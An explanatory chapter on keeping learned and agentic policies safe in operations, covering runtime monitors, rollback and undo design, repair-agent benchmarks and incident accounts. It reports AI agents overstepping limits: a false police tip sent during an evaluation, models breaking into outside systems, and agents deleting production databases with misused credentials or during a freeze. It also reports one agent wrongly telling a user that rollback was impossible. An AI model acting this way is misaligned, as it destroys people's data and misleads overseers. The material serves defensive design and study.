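### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

A betting test can also use warning signs that appear before any harm. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply such a test to systems with random disturbances. A barrier certificate for such a system assigns each state $x$ a number $B(x)$ that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe area. While the system runs, $B$ must not rise on average. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe area from state $x$ is at most $B(x)$, so it is at most 5% when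 $B(x) = 0.05$.

Engineers often have to learn $B$ from data, so it may be wrong, and a certificate that was right can become wrong when the equipment changes. Cao and colleagues test whether $B$ still behaves as it should by updating a score after each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\bigr).$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier steps. It is larger when $B$ has been rising steadily, zero when $B$ has been falling, and never large enough to make the score negative. If $\lambda_t$ is 5 and $B$ rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the score grows by 10%.

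The first tests used simulated systems, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states and a false-alarm limit of 5%. With correct certificates, the highest false-alarm rate for any starting state was 0.9%. With incorrect certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of starting states. A simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when $B$ itself has grown twentyfold, exceeded 5% for only 18% to 24% of them.

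In a second experiment, a learned policy controlled a robot arm that opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. Cao and colleagues introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. When the alarm sounded, the arm stopped and locked its joints. They compared three thresholds, with up to 300 steps per run:

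| Score that triggers the alarm | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the safe area |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 83 of 180 |
| 546, falling to 10 | 10% | 65 of 180 |
| 10 throughout | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| 3.7, rising to 10 | 27% | 19 of 180 |

The most sensitive setting prevented 64 of the 83 exits. Its guarantee against false alarms was much weaker, although no run without a fault set off an alarm. The alarm sounded in 137 of the 180 faulty runs, so it stopped at least 54 arms that would have stayed in the safe area. This had little effect on the work completed here, because the faulty arms rarely completed their tasks anyway. They completed 12 tasks without the stop and 10 with it.

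The 19 remaining exits were mostly too fast for the monitor to catch. In some runs the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence for an alarm. A fixed limit on the arm's position or speed, like those a validator enforces, would suit those cases better.

An alarm means that the safety argument no longer fits the observations, but it does not predict harm. In one simulated system, 47% of runs set off an alarm although none left the safe area. Harm can also occur without an alarm, because a certificate that allows a 5% risk can be correct even when some runs end badly.

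### What to do after the alarm

The response can become stricter as the evidence gets stronger. A healthy policy has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching a score of 5, so that score justifies a mild step, such as cutting the fleet's limit from 100 drains an hour to 5 an hour. At a score of 20, the software could pause the policy and use the fallback. SRSly's automatic braking is a simpler version of the same idea.

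Deciding when to resume is harder. SOL restarts the actuator loop when its outcome check passes again. This works for SmartOverclock because the check measures the customer's workload, which continues during the pause. It would not work for a check that counts harmful drains, because that count falls to zero during a pause even if nobody has fixed the fault. The fleet's operators would need other evidence, such as a repaired sensor or a sound set of proposals in shadow mode. They could then restart with a small canary.

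If the policy itself is at fault, the recorded failures can help retrain it. Yu and colleagues repeat a cycle of monitoring and retraining until the monitor finds no more violations. Cao and colleagues used their recorded runs to correct the robot policy's commands. Afterwards the arm completed 101 of the 180 faulty runs instead of 12, and left the safe area once. In one of the simulated systems, retraining both the policy and the certificate cut the share of unsafe runs from 42.88% to 0.04%.

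Cao and colleagues obtained these results from the same starting states they had used before the update. A policy can learn to handle the failures in its training data and still fail in new situations. If a monitor stops finding violations, this shows only that they have become rare in the situations it covers.

### Testing the retrained policy on the log

A weighted replay of recorded decisions is an easy first test of a retrained policy, as it is of any new policy. But logs usually contain less evidence than one would expect from their size.

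Suppose the fleet's old policy drained servers that showed a certain warning, except for a random 5% that it left alone, and the new policy would leave them all alone. If the log covers 1,000 such warnings, only 50 records are relevant to the new policy. Even if none of them ended in harm, the true harm rate could be as high as $3/50$, or 6%. Fifty records are enough to reject a terrible policy but too few to approve a good one. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take 1,500 such records, none of which ended in harm.

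A predictor of harm can make better use of the other 950 records. Let $\hat h(x,a)$ be the predicted harm of action $a$ in situation $x$. The doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat h(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = \pi(x_i)]}{p_i}\bigl(h_i - \hat h(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\pi(x_i)$ is the new policy's action, and $a_i$, $p_i$ and $h_i$ are again the old policy's action, its probability and the resulting harm. The first term is the prediction for the new action. The second corrects it, using the records in which the old policy happened to take that action. If the predictor says 3% but harm followed in 5% of those records, the correction raises the estimate by about two percentage points. On average the estimate is right if either the predictor or the recorded probabilities are right.

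Neither method works well on long sequences. If a new agent makes five consecutive choices that the old agent made only 5% of the time each, only one recorded sequence in 3.2 million will match.

### Learning without falling far below the old policy

Because the log can't settle the question, the new policy has to gather evidence on the live system. Conservative bandit algorithms limit what this costs. A bandit problem is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and finds out only the result of the option it took. The conservative version requires that the learner's total reward never fall more than a set fraction $\varepsilon$ below what the old policy would have earned:

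$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for every } t,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward from decision $i$ and $\mu_0$ is the old policy's average reward.

Suppose the old policy completes 90% of its drains without losing a job, and the operators accept a 5% shortfall. The learner then needs an average of at least $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$ successful drains per attempt. After 200 drains by the old policy, it has about 180 successes. That is enough for $180/0.855$, or 210 drains, so the learner can try the new policy ten times even if every trial fails. If nine succeed, the total rises to 189, which allows eleven more trials. If too many fail, the learner has to return to the old policy until it has enough successes to try again. Actual algorithms also have to allow for luck, so they count only a cautious estimate of the new policy's results.

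SmartOverclock's random choices have no such budget and continue at the same 10% rate even while the outcomes are bad. That is tolerable when a bad choice wastes one second's power. The conservative rule limits only the total harm, so it would allow a trial that destroys a database if enough routine successes came first. Operators should use the rule only for actions with small, limited harm and exclude all others from the experiment.

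### What defeats feedback

All these methods rely on somebody recording the harm, which can take a long time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip from an invented witness. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police dated the tip to 18 July and said that Anthropic had discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later.

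The rules also had a gap here, because Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Nothing in the outcome looked like a failure. The form worked, and the police system marked the tip as spam, so no investigator followed it up and complained. In 72 days, the fleet's model would make about 2,400 proposals.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a sensible condition for ending the pause because it requires evidence about the monitor as well as the model.

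Searching old records can reveal harmful behaviour only if the search covers the relevant ones. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across that set only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, first selecting 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and then having a model review those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding known cases again is a useful test of a search, but four cases are too few to estimate how often it misses incidents.

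Some outcomes never become visible, however long operators wait. If all 64 servers that the fleet's model flags run well after a reboot, nobody can tell which 13 reboots were unnecessary. Random exploration like Narya's would show how many flagged servers fail without a reboot. At a rate of 5%, though, it would leave about three servers untreated each time, and two or three of those would fail. That risk may be acceptable for servers whose jobs can restart elsewhere, but too high for one that holds the last copy of a database.

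A metric can also measure the wrong thing. SmartOverclock treats more instructions per second as a sign that a program benefits from a faster processor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an imperfect substitute for the customer's experience. For example, some programs wait for work by running an empty loop, which a faster processor only runs more often. The outcome check would probably miss this too, because an empty loop keeps the processor active. In the fleet, a policy that learns to minimise unexpected crashes could do so by rebooting servers constantly. The metric should count the interruptions that reboots cause along with the crashes they prevent.

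SmartHarvest shows how a policy can distort its own training data. Suppose a customer has eight cores and the agent lends out four. If the customer uses the other four, the data shows a demand for four, although the customer may have wanted seven. A model trained on this data will lend out four again, and the next reading will seem to confirm its choice. The misleading data in the failure test was of this kind, and response times rose by up to 40%. SmartHarvest now discards readings from periods when the customer used every available core. The model therefore learns nothing from the busiest periods, and the agent relies on its outcome check, which measures how long customers' programs wait for a core.

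Corrupted telemetry can disable the alarm. SOL's range check caught impossible readings, but a sensor stuck at a plausible value would pass. Missing data can be worse, because if the service that records lost jobs crashes, the betting test counts every action as harmless, multiplies the score by 0.96 each time, and makes the policy look safer the longer the service is down. The monitor should therefore count a drain as harmless only when the scheduler confirms that its jobs are running elsewhere, and it should pause the policy if too many confirmations are missing. Operators can also test the whole chain by inserting a few fake harm records, marked for later removal, and measuring how long the alarm takes to sound.

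## When can a harmful action be undone?

An alarm can stop a policy, but the servers the policy wrongly drained stay out of service until somebody returns them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language-model agents recover from faults, sorts the effects of actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. After a reversible action, software can restore the earlier state exactly. After a compensatable one, it can only make up for the damage, for example by refunding a wrong charge, and an irreversible action can't be undone or made up for.

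| Action | What operators can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Halve a server's share of traffic | Restore the old number | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Reboot a server during a long job | Start the job again | The lost hours of computing |
| Charge a customer twice | Refund one charge | Bank fees and a complaint |
| Schedule a deletion for 48 hours later | Cancel it in time | An outage, if the data was already offline |
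| Email a password to a stranger | Change the password | Whatever the stranger did first |
| Email a medical record to a stranger | Nothing | The leak |

Whether a harmful action can be undone depends on the system as much as on the action. If the mail server holds every message for ten minutes before sending it, a wrong email can be cancelled during that time. Designers can therefore make some actions easier to undo.

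### Why the old policy doesn't repair the damage

Suppose a retrained model wrongly drains 80 servers before an alarm goes off, and operators restore the previous version. This stops the wrongful drains, but it doesn't return the 80 servers to service, because the previous version can only propose drains and reboots. The bad version's actions also remain in the log, where they can skew the next round of training.

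To undo harmful actions, operators need a record of every action, with its target, its time, the version of the policy that proposed it, and the values before and after. They can then reverse the actions, starting with the latest. If the policy changed a setting from 10 to 20 and later from 20 to 40, undoing the earlier change first would leave the setting at 20 instead of 10.

Restoring an old value can cause harm if someone else has changed the value since the action. Say the policy cut a server's traffic weight from 100 to 50, and an engineer then set it to 0 because the server was failing. Restoring 100 would send users to a failing server. The undo program should restore the old value only if the current value is still the one the policy wrote, and otherwise leave the decision to a person.

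### Snapshots, delays and safe repeats

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it removes the harmful change, along with every legitimate change made since the snapshot. If a system takes a snapshot every 24 hours and the alarm comes 10 hours after a harmful action, restoring the last good snapshot can lose up to 34 hours of work. Many databases also log each change, so engineers can restore the snapshot and replay the log up to just before the mistake. They still have to decide what to do with the last 10 hours of changes, some of which may depend on the mistake.

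Snapshots also expire. If operators keep them for a week and a harm takes 10 to 30 days to show, as Narya's could, no snapshot from before the mistake remains. Live copies don't solve this, because a deletion can remove them too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a deletion that also removed copies in another region. The $124 billion fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company.

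Delayed deletion leaves time to notice a mistake. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how the cloud provider Railway does this for volumes, the virtual disks that hold its customers' data. The software marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If one of them cancels, it restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data when the time is up. In the published code, though, the software deleted the volume immediately and irreversibly if the request didn't ask for the delay or lacked a user's name.

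The delay before data is permanently deleted has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake. For a database that customers use every minute, 48 hours is plenty, but two months may pass before anyone notices that an archive of quarterly accounts is missing. Taking the data offline as soon as the delay starts helps, because anyone who depends on it will complain while it still exists.

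A database transaction applies either all of its changes or none of them, so a failure halfway leaves nothing to clean up. But draining a server before a reboot involves a scheduler, a load balancer and the server itself, and no single database controls all three. Engineers instead use a saga, in which every step has a compensating action meant to reverse it. If the reboot fails, the software reopens the server to new work and then moves its jobs back.

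Sagas and retries both depend on commands that are safe to repeat, which engineers call idempotent. "Set the weight to 50" is idempotent, while "lower the weight by 50" is not. The difference matters when the network loses a confirmation, because the sender can't tell whether the command took effect.

Sah and colleagues tested two small language models on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. They ran each trial twice, once normally and once with the confirmation lost after the action had taken effect. The models succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. In the trials where the normal run succeeded, only 46.7% of the runs with a lost confirmation also succeeded.

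Agents that simply retried requests caused duplicate effects, such as a second payment, in 53.3% of trials. An idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request, can prevent this. Duplicates fell to zero on the three tasks whose servers checked the keys, but only to 45.4% across all 12 tasks, because most of the servers ignored the keys. An agent that kept its own journal of requests still caused duplicates in 51.7% of trials, because the journal recorded what the agent had sent but not what the server had done. The fleet's operators therefore have to build this protection into the actuator, whichever model they use.

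### Agents that undo their own repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that repair cloud systems. One agent detects failures, one diagnoses them, one makes repairs, and one undoes repairs that fail. Only the last two can change the system.

The agents measure the system's condition by a severity score,

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L,$$

where $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service commitments, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity. Before a repair, the repair agent records the state of the system. It then runs its commands and measures the severity again. If the score is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

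Chen and colleagues call the resulting property transactional no-regression, which means that between repairs, the severity score never exceeds its level when the agents first found the failure. The proof is that a repair is kept only if it does not raise the score, and undoing a repair returns the score to its earlier value.

The proof needs two assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
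- Undoing a repair restores the recorded state exactly.

A further requirement limits each repair to 20 commands, which keeps it short and easier to reverse.

To make exact undo possible, the software blocks any action that has no matching undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It keeps the recorded states in a stack and restores them from the top, so the latest change is undone first. This approach suits Kubernetes, where operators describe the state they want and the system works towards it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems.

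In one of the paper's examples, the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo returns it to 15. The other agents observe only the severity of 15 before and after. But customers are affected while the severity is higher, and the undo doesn't recover the requests that failed in between. The limit of 20 commands doesn't bound that harm well, because a single command can take a service down.

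The guarantee also depends on how well the score measures harm. The rule accepts an equal score, so the undo agent keeps a useless repair, as well as one that destroys data without setting off an alert. The proof covers only changes that the agents make. If a disk fails elsewhere during a good repair, the score may rise and the undo agent will remove the repair.

On two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as the best earlier agents, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Some of these problems were too easy, though. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on STRATUS, note in *SREGym* that in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, restarting programs repeatedly clears the alert without fixing the fault.

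*SREGym* is a harder test, with 90 problems on live systems, and it checks whether the fault itself is gone. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of failures, the highest rate of any agent, which Clark and colleagues credit to its practice of undoing and retrying. It repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, averaging 3.8 attempts on such failures. But an agent that undoes an action still needs a better idea for its next attempt, and with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, STRATUS's overall rate was 40.4%, the lowest in the test.

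Clark and colleagues also added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. STRATUS's rate with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, while Claude Code's rate with the same model went from 75.6% to 76.3%. The disturbances may have made good repairs look like failures, leading the undo agent to reverse them. Clark and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that agents in general tend to pursue the first anomaly they notice.

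*AOI* (2026), which presents a competing system, criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. STRATUS stops its diagnosis agent from changing anything, but its repair agent both plans repairs and carries them out. In *AOI*'s design, the component that reasons cannot run commands, and the one that runs them accepts only those on a strict list.

### Repairs that don't work

Agents in *SREGym* handle one failure scenario at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a live system in which about 60 faults appear over an hour, with about six active at once. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the test software removes it. Every two minutes the agent receives the list of alerts and can restart, scale or reconfigure services, roll them back to an earlier version, or change their code.

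Ten methods were tested, nine of them with two inexpensive language models each. None repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The best overall score was 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and finding causes.

The agents mostly acted on the right services but applied the wrong remedy. For nearly all the methods that acted regularly, more than half of the actions targeted a service with an active fault. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them targeted faults that were never repaired. The same was true of 28 of the 30 actions taken by another agent, OpenSRE. A fixed table of rules with no language model took 179 actions, of which 4 targeted a fault that was later repaired.

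Some runs failed because the agent applied the correct remedy too late. In one, Claude Code identified a service running a faulty new version, but it made two useless configuration changes and proposed a patch that the safety layer rejected. By the time it rolled the service back to the earlier version, which was the correct remedy, the fault had only two minutes left to run. In another run with the same kind of fault, an agent built on the alert-management software Keep chose a rollback within three minutes, and it worked.

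ReAct repaired half of the faults when there were only five, all of which stayed active until the end. It repaired 18% when there were ten, and 0.6% in the full test. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults is probably only part of the reason.

With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine language-model methods left users with more errors and delays than having no agent, and the worst reached 150% of the no-action level. No method attempted a forbidden operation such as deleting the whole environment, so a list of forbidden actions could not have prevented the extra errors. But the error and delay figures are noisy. ORBIT never carried out a repair, yet its figure with Kimi K2.5 was 93% of the no-action level, so differences of several percentage points mean little.

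A failed restart leaves little to undo, but a changed setting stays until somebody removes it. The next engineer then has to deal with both the original fault and the agent's changes. STRATUS's rule would keep such changes if they did no measurable harm. A rule that kept a repair only if severity fell would undo more of them, but it would also undo the first half of a two-step repair. STRATUS was not among the ten methods, so nobody knows how much undo would have helped here.

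Neither *SREGym* nor *SRE-Marathon* used a real production system, which is typical. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) reviewed 1,794 studies, and only 15.8% of those with a clear type of evidence used production data or deployments.

### One deletion at PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026 happened in production. Two first-hand accounts agree on the main events. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is by the company's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* is by Abdelwahab, writing for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

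The coding agent, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. In a file unrelated to its task, it found a token (a password for software) that Crane had created to manage internet domain names, but that also allowed every other operation on the account. The agent sent Railway one deletion request, which removed the production data and the volume's backups.

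Different safeguards could have interrupted the sequence at each step:

| What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| After a login problem, the agent chose to delete a volume | A rule that sends login problems to a person |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping long-lived tokens out of files that agents can read |
| The token gave access to the whole account | A token limited to staging |
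| The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | A check by the provider of what was using the volume |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | The 48-hour delay that its website already applied |
| The backups went too | Backups that the same token could not delete |

The safeguards in the last two rows are the most dependable because they work regardless of why the agent deletes the volume. Those in the first two rows require someone to foresee a particular mistake. Crane's project had written rules against destructive commands, but the agent violated them.

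A rate limit could not have helped, because one request did all the damage. Fast detection didn't help either. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the request had already finished.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone, and he restored a copy that was three months old. People then came to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of their bookings. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate off-site copies for disasters.

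Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once the chief executive was in touch with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The deletion was therefore reversible, but for about two days the customer could not know that.

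On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same type of request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only on the website. The employee did not mention off-site copies. Railway therefore knew before the PocketOS deletion that its software interface bypassed the delay. After the PocketOS case, it applied the delay to all deletions, including those of backups.

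An undo that usually works still leaves some risk. If losing a database would cost $1 million and restoring it works 95% of the time, each wrong deletion costs $50,000 on average, plus the cost of the outage. Operators can find out how often restoring works by practising restores on a spare system.

### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the product. Fortune (2025) reports that it wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's permission to make changes.

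The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The PocketOS agent made the opposite mistake by assuming that its deletion would do little harm. Operators should work out in advance which actions are reversible, and test this, instead of asking the agent.

Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 that the Financial Times later linked to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that access permissions were broader than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only a cost-analysis service in one of its regions in China.

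These accounts are compatible, since an agent can choose a bad action after a person has given it too much access. Either way, the permissions were easier to fix than the agent's choices. The case also shows that a reversible action can still disrupt customers, who have to wait while software recreates the environment it deleted.

Cyera, a data-security company, has compiled a list of 188 AI incidents. The list helps readers trace first-hand reports like Crane's, but it can't show how often agents do damage, because it doesn't include the number of actions agents carried out without harm. Cyera also has a commercial reason to collect alarming cases, and companies seldom publicise deletions they cancelled in time.
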